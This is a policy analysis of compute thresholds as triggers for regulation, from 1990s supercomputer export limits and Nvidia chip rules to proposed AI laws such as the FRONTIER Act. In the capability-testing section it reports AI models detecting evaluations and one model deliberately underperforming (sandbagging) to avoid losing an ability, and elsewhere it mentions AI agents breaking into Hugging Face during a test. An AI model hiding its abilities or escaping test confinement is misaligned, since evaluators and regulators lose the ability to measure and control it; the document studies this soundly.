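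The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 1 countries (Western Europe, Japan and other close partners) could buy any computer without an individual licence. Tier 2, which included South Korea and much of Latin America, had a limit of 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3, which included China, India, Pakistan and Russia, had limits of 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones. Tier 4 countries, such as Iran and North Korea, could buy almost nothing.

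| Change announced | Licence needed above (MTOPS) | Advance notice needed above (MTOPS) | Notice level took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | None | |
| 1994 | 1,500 | None | |
| October 1995 | 7,000 | None | |
| November 1997 (statute) | 7,000 | 2,000 | 3 February 1998 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 | Early 2000 |
| 1 February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 | 14 August 2000 |
| 3 August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | 26 February 2001 |
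| 10 January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | 20 March 2001 |
| 2 January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | 3 March 2002 |

The licence limits in the table from October 1995 onwards are for civilian buyers in tier 3. Military buyers had lower limits until October 2000.

### The 1998 statute and its waiting period

The notice levels in the table come from the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998. Russia had evaded the licence rules to obtain 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory, and a Chinese military institute had acquired a Sun Microsystems machine. In July 1997 the Senate voted 72 to 27 to have GAO study the sale of mid-range computers, according to the Congressional Record's *DOD Authorization Bill Conference Report* (1997). The final bill went further, and President Clinton signed it on 18 November after twice threatening a veto, according to the Arms Control Association's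 *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened* (1997).

A company that wanted to sell a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country now had to notify the Commerce Department, even if the sale had not previously needed a licence. Under the procedure set out in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Exports of High Performance Computers Under License Exception CTP* (1998), Commerce passed each notice to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and the arms control agency within 24 hours. If any of them objected within ten days, the company needed a licence. American companies were exporting only about two such computers a week, according to the Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers*, although officials had warned of a "bureaucratic logjam".

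To raise the notice level, the president had to send Congress a report covering whether other countries already sold comparable computers, every militarily significant use of computers at the new level, and how those uses would affect national security. The new level could not take effect until 180 days later.

Under a policy of July 1999, the administration was reviewing its limits every six months, about as long as it took for a new notice level to take effect. Each new notice level was therefore outdated almost as soon as it applied. The 12,500-MTOPS level took effect on 14 August 2000, eleven days after the president announced a limit of 28,000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) raised the licence limit to 28,000 immediately, on 13 October, but had to leave the notice level at 12,500 until February. In the meantime, a company selling a 20,000-MTOPS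 computer to a civilian buyer in China needed no licence but still had to give notice and wait ten days.

Congress cut the wait to 60 days on 30 October 2000. Under the amended text, in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604*, days after Congress has adjourned for the session don't count. The shorter wait applied only to later reports, so the August increase still had to wait 180 days. *High Performance Computers* (2002), a chapter of an official report on export controls, records that the next increase, to a notice level of 85,000, took effect on 20 March 2001. It replaced the 28,000 level, which had lasted 22 days.

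The statute also required the Commerce Department to check on every computer above 2,000 MTOPS after delivery to a tier 3 country. As first passed, it provided no way to raise that figure. William Reinsch, the official in charge of export controls, objected that the checks would continue "in perpetuity". Congress tied the checks to the adjustable notice level in October 1999, but the department still had about 700 overdue inspections by January 2002. Some were for computers no longer advanced enough to need controls. Chinese authorities had refused access to some advanced machines with potential military uses.

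### Clusters of ordinary computers

GAO's *Export Controls* (December 2000) concluded that the system was ineffective because buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters. Engineers had already used readily available parts to build clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit of 28,000. GAO included a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country.

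A cluster was an imperfect substitute. Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that running one was harder than building it. Without a vendor's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. The limit could still make a foreign laboratory's work slower and less convenient, even if it couldn't deny the laboratory the computing power.

GAO also reported that government experts and manufacturers widely agreed that MTOPS was "outdated and invalid" as a measure. It depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and ignored how quickly data reached the processor from memory. An expert meeting in 1997 had found that a computer's actual performance could differ by a factor of two from what its MTOPS score suggested. Commerce's advisers had examined three other measures, but none solved the problem of clusters.

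The reports to Congress were another weakness. A Pentagon-sponsored study had identified 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, 47 of them on machines between 20,000 and 28,000. The president's August 2000 report discussed only 22 and did not assess what any of them meant for national security. Congress therefore never received the analysis that the waiting period had given it time to study.

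The administration based its limits on what the industry expected to sell. The administration expected eight-processor computers of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available in early 2001, so it set the limit at 28,000 MTOPS. This was a sensible estimate of which exports the government could still control, but computers below the limit were not necessarily harmless.

Market forecasts could also be too high. The 2002 limit of 190,000 matched a server with 32 Intel Itanium chips, which the government expected to become common. GAO later found that this "has not materialized", IT World Canada reported. Of the ten companies GAO surveyed, only Unisys had such a server. A regulator who sets a threshold ahead of the market to avoid frequent revision risks the same mistake.

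### Replacing the measure

In a 1995 Stanford study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense Departments, experts told the government that MTOPS was a poor measure. In January 2001 President Clinton said that he supported ending the computer controls because there was no meaningful standard, but that the 1998 statute required him to keep them. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the statute's computer provisions.

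The replacement came through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls. Its members agreed on a new formula in December 2005, and the export bureau, by then renamed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), adopted it four months later, on 24 April 2006 (BIS 2006). The bureau had taken a year to adopt an earlier Wassenaar change, which raised a related control level from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, according to its *High Performance Computer Update* (2003).

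The new measure, adjusted peak performance, is

APP = Σ W × R

R is a processor's peak rate of 64-bit floating-point operations, in trillions per second, and the sum covers all the processors. The weight W is 0.9 for a vector processor, which applies one instruction to many numbers at once, and 0.3 for any other. A machine with 1,000 non-vector processors, each with a peak of 4 billion operations a second, has a total peak of 4 trillion and an APP of 1.2. A vector supercomputer with the same total peak has an APP of 3.6.

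The formula therefore focused on specialised machines, which were harder to assemble from shop-bought parts. It still measured theoretical speed, and McLoughlin and Fergusson report criticism that changing the unit did nothing about the spread of computing technology.

The 1998 statute remained in force after the Commerce Department stopped using MTOPS, the measure written into it. Eleven years after that change, in June 2017, President Trump delegated the statute's required reports on notice levels to the Secretary of Commerce.

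### Limits on AI chips

In October 2022 the department introduced performance limits for AI chips. A chip needed a licence for export to China if it met both of these conditions:

- its processing score, in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits, was at least 4,800;
- it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.

The second condition targeted clustering, because slow connections between chips in a training cluster leave them idle. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and it communicates at 600 gigabytes a second.

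The controls covered only chips that met both the processing and connection-speed thresholds, so Nvidia only had to bring a chip below one of them. In November 2022 it announced the A800, an A100 with its connections slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 followed in 2023. Its processing score was more than three times the limit, but its slower connections kept it legal to export. The Chinese company DeepSeek later reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

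In October 2023 the department removed the condition on connections, so a score of 4,800, now called total processing performance, was enough by itself to require a licence. It also added a second test:

performance density = total processing performance ÷ chip area in square millimetres

A chip with a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92 needs a licence. Without the density test, a buyer could have replaced one large chip with several small ones made by the same advanced process. A lower band covers chips that score at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. Exporters of these chips can notify the department 25 days ahead instead of applying for a full licence, much as under the 1998 statute.

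| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Connection speed (GB/s) | Performance density | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Free | Licence |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | Free | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Free | Free |
| H200 | About 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | Licence | Licence |

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after the 2023 rule. Its score is 1.3% below the lower band's 2,400, and its density is too low for the band's other test. But it reads its memory faster than the much more powerful H100, and the 2023 rule didn't count memory speed. Memory speed matters for running a finished model because the chip has to keep fetching the model's parameters. The H20 is therefore much weaker for training than for running models.

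In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that the H20 needed a licence after all, but it did not change the published thresholds. In July it said it would grant the licences.

A January 2026 rule kept the 4,800 threshold but changed the licensing policy for chips above it. The department had generally refused to license these chips for China, but it now considers applications case by case if a chip scores below 21,000 and has total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Exporters must also meet other conditions, including a cap on shipments to China relative to shipments to the United States. Nvidia's H200 qualifies for case-by-case review, with a score of about 15,800 and memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second, but its newer B200 does not, because it scores about 36,000.

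### How far the comparison with models holds

Export officials had to choose whether to set their limit according to what computers the market offered or what computing power was dangerous. The European Commission faces the same choice over its threshold of 10^25 operations. Engineers designed the F-22 fighter with a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. By 2004 an ordinary new desktop computer performed at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so no realistic limit could have kept the computing power used for the F-22 from a foreign aircraft designer. When officials raised the limit, they gave up trying to restrict computers for older military uses and concentrated on newer ones.

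For exports, that concession was usually right. If a laboratory in Beijing can buy an equivalent computer from another country or assemble one from parts, an American licence requirement protects nobody and costs an American company a sale. Duties on AI developers don't lose their purpose in the same way, because testing a model for dangerous abilities can help its developer prevent misuse even if ten other companies have similar models. The steady rise in MTOPS limits is therefore weak support for raising a compute threshold for AI models.

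The history of substitution applies better to AI rules. Buyers replaced one controlled computer with many uncontrolled ones, and Nvidia gave up whichever chip feature the rule measured and kept the rest. AI developers have similar substitutes in distillation and inference. However, they have less reason than chipmakers to aim just below a threshold, because crossing it brings regulatory obligations, whereas a refused export licence closes off a whole market.

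Chips are also easier to classify. A chip's processing speed appears on its data sheet, and anyone who doubts the figure can buy the chip and test it. Outsiders often can't check a model's training compute, as with Kimi K3. Even with hardware, inspectors in the 1990s struggled to find out who was using exported computers. A regulator of models would have to verify both a model's training compute and its use.

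The speed of the chip revisions is a poor guide to how fast other agencies could act. The department rewrote the 2022 rule in about a year, while the federal rules in GAO's sample took an average of four years. One reason, given in the department's Federal Register (2002) notice for the 190,000 limit, is that rules involving a military or foreign affairs function don't have to go through public comment first. A 2018 statute now gives export controls a broader exemption. An agency setting safety duties for American developers would probably not be exempt.

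Fast revision also disrupted business. Within about three months, the US government restricted the H20, which had been legal to sell to China, and then promised to license it. Nvidia recorded a charge of several billion dollars on chips and orders meant for China. Equally abrupt changes to rules on AI models would disrupt planned training runs, but a regulator can correct some mistakes about models that it can't correct about chips. It has little power over an H800 already in a Chinese data centre, but it can still apply a new rule to a model that runs only on its developer's servers.

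## Triggers designed to age more slowly

American export officials eventually changed both the limit and the quantity they measured. Legislators who want an AI law to last longer can do the same. They can keep counting operations but let the threshold change, or they can attach duties to something else, such as test results, an official decision, the number of users, a company's finances or an activity. These triggers also go out of date, but for different reasons, so one can sometimes still work when another is outdated.

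### A threshold that moves with the frontier

Erben and colleagues give the example of a frontier-linked threshold set at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. With Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, which is five times the EU's figure and half of California's. If a company then trained a model with 2 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would rise to 2 × 10^26 without a vote. The regulator's workload would stay fairly steady, at 14 to 16 new models a year in Kumar and Manning's forecast.

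The EU's Digital Services Act already ties a threshold to population. The threshold is 45 million monthly users, a tenth of the EU's population, and the Commission must adjust it if the population changes by at least 5%. This works because population figures are public and change slowly.

The size of the largest training run is usually a trade secret. Epoch AI's inferred estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so if a threshold based on such an estimate came out at 5 × 10^25, the correct figure could easily be 2.3 × 10^25 or 1.1 × 10^26. A regulator could use the confidential totals that developers report, but anyone could work out the leading developer's total by multiplying the published threshold by ten.

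Erben and colleagues also warn that leading laboratories could time their disclosures to influence the threshold. Suppose a company has finished a run of 10^27 operations and still sells several older models trained with about 8 × 10^25. Announcing the new run would raise the threshold from 5 × 10^25 to 10^26 and free the older models from the rules. If only its competitors sell such models, the company would gain by not disclosing the run, because those models would stay regulated.

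The concern about planning seems less serious. The threshold is tied to the largest training run so far, which can only grow, so the threshold never falls. If a developer is surprised, it is usually because it has fewer duties than it expected.

Tying the threshold to the general growth of training runs would make it less sensitive to one company's announcements. A law could set it at 5 × 10^25 for July 2025 and multiply it by five every year, giving 2.5 × 10^26 in July 2026 and 1.25 × 10^27 in July 2027. Developers could plan years ahead, but the schedule would depend on a forecast. If the largest runs grew only threefold a year, the threshold would climb from a tenth of the largest run to almost half within three years. American export officials made a similar forecasting mistake when they set a limit to match a 32-processor server that hardly anyone built.

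Neither version accounts for improvements in algorithms, an omission that Erben and colleagues consider the design's most critical limitation. If Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 on as many tokens as its predecessor, K3 used about 10^25 operations, and the schedule's threshold for its launch month would be about 25 times too high to cover it.

They therefore propose that officials also review the number twice a year, considering how many models it covers, how much recent models have improved and how efficient algorithms have become. In their longer discussion, they lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, which could act between reviews if something unexpected happened. Because training runs typically take two to six months, they suggest that regulators publish a projected range for future thresholds. If a regulator had to lower the number, it might also need a cut-off date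 so that the lower threshold didn't apply to old models.

The EU's procedure for changing its threshold is poorly suited to twice-yearly reviews. Scrutiny of a delegated act takes three to six months, so the next review could begin before the last correction took effect, much as happened with the notice levels for computers in 2000. The Commission could instead use one delegated act to adopt a formula and have its AI Office publish the result every six months. Nobody has tested whether Article 51(3), which lets the Commission amend the thresholds, allows this.

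### Testing for the ability itself

A law could also test directly for the ability that legislators fear instead of using compute as a proxy. For example, a model might face duties if it solved 60% of a set of hacking tasks. The law would then treat K3 and a model trained with a hundred times the compute the same if they performed the same. Two of the six external studies that the Joint Research Centre released in October 2025 concern measures of this kind, one on identifying high-impact capabilities and one on safety benchmarks.

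A benchmark that regulators use to identify the leading models can quickly become outdated. FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's hardest set of mathematics problems, launched in July 2025 with a best score of about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as the Chinese news site QbitAI reported, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch had corrected the set in the meantime and reduced it from 50 problems to 43. Still, a regulator who wrote this benchmark into a rule at its launch would have needed a new benchmark 14 months later.

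Saturation matters less for a test of a fixed level of danger. If solving 60% of the hacking tasks is the point at which a model starts to help criminals, that threshold stays valid even when every new model passes it. But the link between the tasks and real attacks goes out of date, because defenders fix old weaknesses and published solutions end up in training data.

Small tests also give noisy answers. On a test of n independent problems, a model that solves each with probability p has a standard error of

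√(p(1 − p)/n).

If a model's true success rate is exactly at a 50% threshold, the standard error on a 43-problem test is 7.6 percentage points, so the model would usually score anywhere from 35% to 65%. Narrowing that range to between 47% and 53% would take about 1,070 problems. The rule must also specify the number of attempts and the tools allowed. A model that solves 40% of the hacking tasks in one try solves 78% in three independent tries, so the number of tries could determine whether it reaches a 60% threshold.

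Tests become even less reliable if the model can detect them. Needham and colleagues (2025) gave language models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished a random test transcript from a random real one about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

Recognising a test becomes a problem if the model then hides what it can do. In December 2024, Apollo Research, a British organisation that evaluates AI models, published an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet read a document saying that developers would remove a model's arithmetic ability if it scored above 50%. Its score dropped from nearly perfect to about a third. The setting was artificial and the model is now old, but the document described a capability threshold much like one a legislature might write.

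Evaluators can respond by briefly training the model on the tested task, which makes it harder for the model to hide its ability. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained models to hide abilities unless a prompt contained a password, and found that a few good demonstrations were often enough to bring the abilities out. To use this method, a regulator would need access to the model's weights or a developer willing to do the training honestly. Training is also harder if the model never succeeds at the task, because there are no successful attempts to reinforce.

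### Designation case by case

The European Commission's power to designate models, under Article 51(1)(b) of the AI Act, lets officials weigh several kinds of evidence together. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Annex XIII lists what it must consider:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- training compute, or signs of it such as cost and energy use;
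- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
- benchmark results, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU's market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the Union;
- the number of registered end users.

The Commission could, for example, designate Kimi K3 as a model with systemic risk based on its test results and number of users, without first settling whether its training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. If chips, algorithms or products change, the Commission can give more weight to other evidence and amend the criteria in Annex XIII by delegated act.

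The drawback is that a developer can't tell from the Act whether it will be designated. It can argue its case and ask for a reassessment six months after the decision. Ansari cites a broader criticism by Carey, who argues that using "systemic risk" as a trigger builds uncertainty into the law and leaves private companies to define much of the risk.

Designation also depends on officials noticing the model. Some secondary websites claim that the Commission has designated a model below 10^25 FLOP, but this remains unconfirmed. Readers can check the claim against the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish.

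### Counting users

Some harms depend more on how many people use a model than on how capable it is. A chatbot that gives slightly wrong medical advice to 50 million people can do more damage than a far more capable model with a hundred users. Another study in the JRC's collection, led by Paul Röttger and Dirk Hovy, proposes using reach as a reason to classify a model as having systemic risk. Reach means the number of people who interact directly with a model, including through other companies' products, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. Providers would send monthly figures to the AI Office. Those with a few thousand users would be exempt, while those with millions could face extra oversight.

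A count of users stays accurate as algorithms improve, but a threshold based on it could still go out of date as AI becomes ordinary, because a million users may no longer be unusual a year later. Setting the threshold as a share of the population, as in the Digital Services Act, would only partly limit that problem, since many mundane products could still pass it.

Users are hard to count. A developer that sells access to its model may see one customer account with a million people behind it, and a developer that releases open weights sees only downloads. Agents make the count less meaningful, because a single user can run a thousand of them. The count also misses models that a company uses only in-house, because it starts at release, and dangerous models used by only a few skilled attackers. CADE adds that regulators would need new expertise in bias and misinformation, which have little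 to do with the hacking and weapons that compute thresholds target.

### Triggers on an activity

A law can cover internal use more easily if its duties depend on what a company does. It could apply to any company that lets agents attack real software in tests, or that uses AI to design its next models. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, has proposed thresholds for automated AI research. This activity is worth singling out because it could speed up all the others. If AI systems do much of the work of improving AI, dangerous abilities may arrive faster than regulators expect, possibly before the company releases anything.

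Choosing a measure is difficult. Suppose a law applied once AI wrote half of a company's code. Engineers who accept automatic suggestions while typing could push the company over that threshold even though people still made every research decision. A better measure might be the share of research computing spent on experiments that no person chose or approved. Companies could collect that figure continuously, but they would have to interpret it themselves, and a manager could keep it at zero by approving experiments in batches of a thousand.

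Activity triggers go out of date when companies reorganise the work, so legislators would need to revise definitions more often than numbers. These triggers suit risks that start inside the company. A trigger on hacking tests could have required OpenAI, whichever model it used, to check its isolation measures before the July evaluation in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. It would do nothing about a stranger who downloads a model and misuses it.

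### Measuring the company instead of the model

Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan go further in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They would focus regulation mainly on large AI developers, with a trigger such as a developer's total spending on AI research and development.

The argument for company-based triggers is partly that model-based ones work poorly. Apart from the problems with compute, developers change their models so often that it is hard to say where one ends and the next begins. Many of the risks also come from how a company behaves, including how well it protects its weights from theft, whether staff can report problems and how it uses unreleased models. These practices apply across all its models. Governments already supervise banks as institutions in a similar way. A trigger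 based on a company's spending would also spare most small developers, as a compute threshold does.

Company-wide spending covers data, reinforcement learning and failed experiments, which training totals partly leave out. A fixed dollar limit on a single training run is a much worse trigger. If the number of operations per dollar doubles every 2.1 years and efficiency triples each year, the price of a given capability falls about 4.2-fold a year. After three years, a capability that once cost $100 million to train would cost about $1.4 million, a 73-fold drop. The number of operations needed would fall 27-fold, so a dollar limit would become outdated faster than a limit in operations.

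Revenue is easier to audit than compute but is a weaker indicator of danger. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill of July 2026, would cover systems that cost more than $100 million to train at American cloud prices and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill would cover only systems offered to third parties and would exclude incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face break-in, disclosed two days before the bill was introduced, began in a test with an unreleased model, so the bill might not cover the kind of event that drew attention to the problem.

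A trigger could also be based on company value. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed charter system would require congressional approval for AI companies worth at least $1 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Investors can value a laboratory at billions before it sells anything, so this trigger would apply earlier than one based on revenue. However, company values would rise and fall with the stock market, and $1 billion is a low threshold in an industry where a single company can spend $10 billion on computing in a quarter.

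The main objection to regulating only large companies is that small ones can matter too. DeepSeek put the rental cost of its final V3 training run at less than $6 million, excluding earlier research. A small company can distil a stronger model, or remove the safeguards from an open one, for far less than any sensible spending threshold. Rules on a large developer also don't help much once it has released a model's weights, because others can then modify and run the model.

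Defenders of the approach can argue, as defenders of compute thresholds do, that supervising the leaders provides an early warning. But like compute thresholds, the approach does not cover the followers.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act combines several of these ideas. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Its text bases obligations on compute and money (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), although *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes them as depending on what a system can do.

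A company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It must then publish a report on each model it deploys and tell a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

Two higher tiers depend on the company's finances over the previous 36 months, including those of its affiliates. A large developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development. It must also publish a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit and report regularly on the risks of internal use. A very large developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending. It must also hire a licensed outside organisation to assess its safeguards at least every six months.

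Four invented companies show how the conditions interact:

| Company | Largest training run | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established laboratory | 2 × 10^26 | $6 billion | $12 billion | All duties |
| Growing start-up | 2 × 10^26 | $400 million | $3 billion | Framework, audit, reports |
| Independent laboratory with nothing to sell | 10^27 | $20 million | $15 billion | Basic duties only |
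| Efficient laboratory | 9 × 10^25 | $6 billion | $12 billion | None |

The last two results are hard to defend. The laboratory with nothing to sell has the largest model in the table, but its revenue is too low to require it to report on internal use, which may be the model's only use. The efficient laboratory spends as much as the established one but has no duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach would cover both, because a spending trigger doesn't depend on a particular training run or on sales. A company reaches the bill's tiers only through the compute threshold, so the tiers go out of date with it, even though they look like company regulation.

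The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years and may raise them, but the bill gives no power to lower them. This is odd, because the bill requires the same official to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are the usual reason to lower a threshold. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations at one review takes 1.1 × 10^25 two years later. Congress would also have to pass a law to reverse an increase that went too far.

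The bill has stronger rules for updating how companies are assessed than for updating which companies are covered. The Under Secretary must review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year. Organisations that want a licence to assess developers must explain how their methods will keep pace with the technology, and they lose the licence if those methods become obsolete.

The definition of a critical safety incident also improves on California's because it includes loss of control of a model even if no one is hurt. If the model behind the Hugging Face break-in had passed 10^26 operations, OpenAI would have had a much clearer duty to report the incident.

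The compute threshold also limits the bill's emergency powers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional suspension could last up to 45 days, and a suspension after a full finding could last up to 90 days and be renewed. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations isn't a frontier model, so the Secretary couldn't suspend it however dangerous it turned out to be. The bill has no equivalent to Europe's power of designation, which covers that case.

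LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee. Trahan outlined changes on 19 November but had not released the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The July thresholds are therefore the latest published.

### Combining triggers

How a law combines its triggers matters as much as which triggers it uses. Suppose two triggers each miss 20% of dangerous models and wrongly catch 10% of harmless ones, and their mistakes are independent. If meeting either trigger is enough, the law misses only 4% of dangerous models but catches 19% of harmless ones. If a model must meet both, the law misses 36% of dangerous models but catches only 1% of harmless ones. The FRONTIER Act's higher tiers require every condition to be met, while the AI Act accepts either compute or designation.

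In practice, the mistakes of different triggers are seldom independent. Compute and company spending thresholds both miss small, efficient developers, so combining them helps less than a calculation that assumes independence would suggest. A compute threshold works better when paired with designation. The threshold covers large developers before training, when they can still improve security, and designation can cover an efficient model that performs unexpectedly well. Capability tests give officials evidence for designation and give the developer of a harmless model a way to seek an exemption. Ansari likewise considers training thresholds necessary as an initial screen but insufficient alone.

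Neither half of that pair covers internal use well, because officials may not know that an unreleased model exists. A trigger based on spending or on a risky activity would cover more of these cases, provided it applies even to companies below the compute threshold. User numbers are worth adding only if the law also targets harms from mass use.

Every alternative trigger makes it harder for a developer to predict its duties. A company can forecast its compute and spending, but it can't forecast an official's judgement, and it learns its test results only after paying to train the model. Legislators can reduce this uncertainty by timing duties to suit each trigger. Duties to notify regulators and protect the model's weights can start when a developer forecasts that it will cross a compute or spending threshold. Heavier duties can start a fixed period after a test or designation, such as the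 90 days that the FRONTIER Act gives newly large developers. That delay would be too long for a model that is already helping attackers, so regulators would still need an emergency power, which developers can't plan for.

| Trigger | What it measures | Who measures it | When the answer is available | How it goes out of date | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-linked threshold | Training compute relative to the largest run | Developers; regulator sets the reference | Before training | Growth forecast proves wrong; compute says less about ability | Efficient, distilled and reasoning models |
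| Capability test | Performance on chosen tasks | Developer, contractor or public institute | After training | Saturation; leaked answers; tasks no longer resemble real attacks | Untested or hidden abilities; danger during training |
| Designation | Several kinds of evidence together | Regulator, with expert advice | After officials notice the model | Slowly, if officials keep their methods current | Models nobody brings to their attention |
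| Number of users | People who interact with the model | Provider | After release | AI use becomes ordinary; agents replace direct users | Internal use; open weights; a few skilled attackers |
| Revenue | Sales | Company and its auditors | After sales | Inflation and growth of the industry | Laboratories that sell nothing |
| Company spending | Money spent on AI development | Company and its auditors | Partly in advance, from budgets | Industry growth brings in ordinary companies | Small developers; people who modify open models |
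| Activity | A risky practice, such as automated AI research | Company | When the activity starts, or earlier if planned | Companies reorganise the work around the definition | Misuse by outsiders |

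## What happens when a strong regime keeps an outdated trigger

A legislature can choose a sensible trigger, give the regulator the money, skilled staff and legal powers to enforce the law, and then leave the trigger unchanged for too long. Nearly every company obeys, but the duties fall on the wrong models or companies. This differs from weak enforcement, where the law covers the right models and companies but nobody makes the companies comply.

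A simple product shows the difference. Coverage is the share of dangerous models that meet the trigger, and compliance is the share of those covered models whose developers do what the law requires. Then

share of dangerous models under control = coverage × compliance

A strong regime that covers half of the dangerous models with 98% compliance controls 49% of them, the same share as a weak regime that covers 98% with 50% compliance. More inspectors could double the weak regime's share but would add at most one percentage point to the strong regime's. The strong regime's error is also harder to notice, because a regulator can calculate compliance from its own files, while coverage depends on models that nobody had to report.

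The EU comes closest to a strong regime. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) compares the AI Office's new powers to those of European competition regulators. The office can investigate and inspect companies, compel them to hand over information, and impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for continuing infringements. But the office still relies on developers' own figures for training compute, as Ansari points out.

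*Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of specialists in European AI policy, found no strong consensus on whether the AI Act's approach would prove future-proof or whether the AI Office would become a powerful enforcer. If the approach became outdated and the office became powerful, the result would be roughly the scenario described here.

### How far a delay moves the threshold

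If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of g a year, a model trained at a fixed compute threshold will have g^L times as much effective compute after L years without a revision.

| Revision lag (L) | Shift at g = 3 | Shift at g = 6 | Shift at g = 16 | Growth of the largest run, at fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7× | 2.4× | 4× | 2.2× |
| 1 year | 3× | 6× | 16× | 5× |
| 2 years | 9× | 36× | 256× | 25× |
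| 4 years | 81× | 1,296× | 65,536× | 625× |

Now keep the threshold at 10^26 operations from mid-2026 to mid-2030. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, the largest of mid-2026 took about 2.5 × 10^27 operations, or 25 times the threshold. Another developer could match that model without crossing the threshold after

ln 25 / ln g

years. That is 2.9 years at g = 3, 1.8 years at g = 6 and 1.2 years at g = 16. At the middle rate, a model as capable as the largest of mid-2026 could escape the law by the spring of 2028.

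Fivefold growth may not last until 2030. If it did, the largest run would use about 1.6 × 10^30 operations and cost around $150 billion, at the prices and rate of price decline that Heim and Koessler cite. Slower growth would bring fewer ordinary models over the threshold, but efficient models would still fall below it.

### When control through compute stops working

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett asks how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. The regime he examines is far stricter than any law in force. States would ban training above a set number of operations, move large clusters of chips into monitored data centres, track newly made chips and restrict research that weakens the threshold. He argues that training thresholds work only while advanced models need large, monitored clusters to train and while models trained below the threshold are not dangerous.

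Enforcement has failed if a developer can train a dangerous model on hidden chips, and the trigger has failed if a developer can train one openly and legally below the compute threshold.

Distributed training, which spreads one run across many small clusters, threatens the first condition. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their maximum size, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic or using intelligence agencies. A strong regime could do all of these. Better algorithms threaten both conditions, and Barnett considers their progress almost impossible to reverse.

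Inference can also weaken the second condition if a model becomes dangerous when it runs for long enough. Barnett notes that this might take so much computation that only large, already monitored clusters could do it. If so, a regulator could also check how those clusters are used, which a trigger based on training alone doesn't require.

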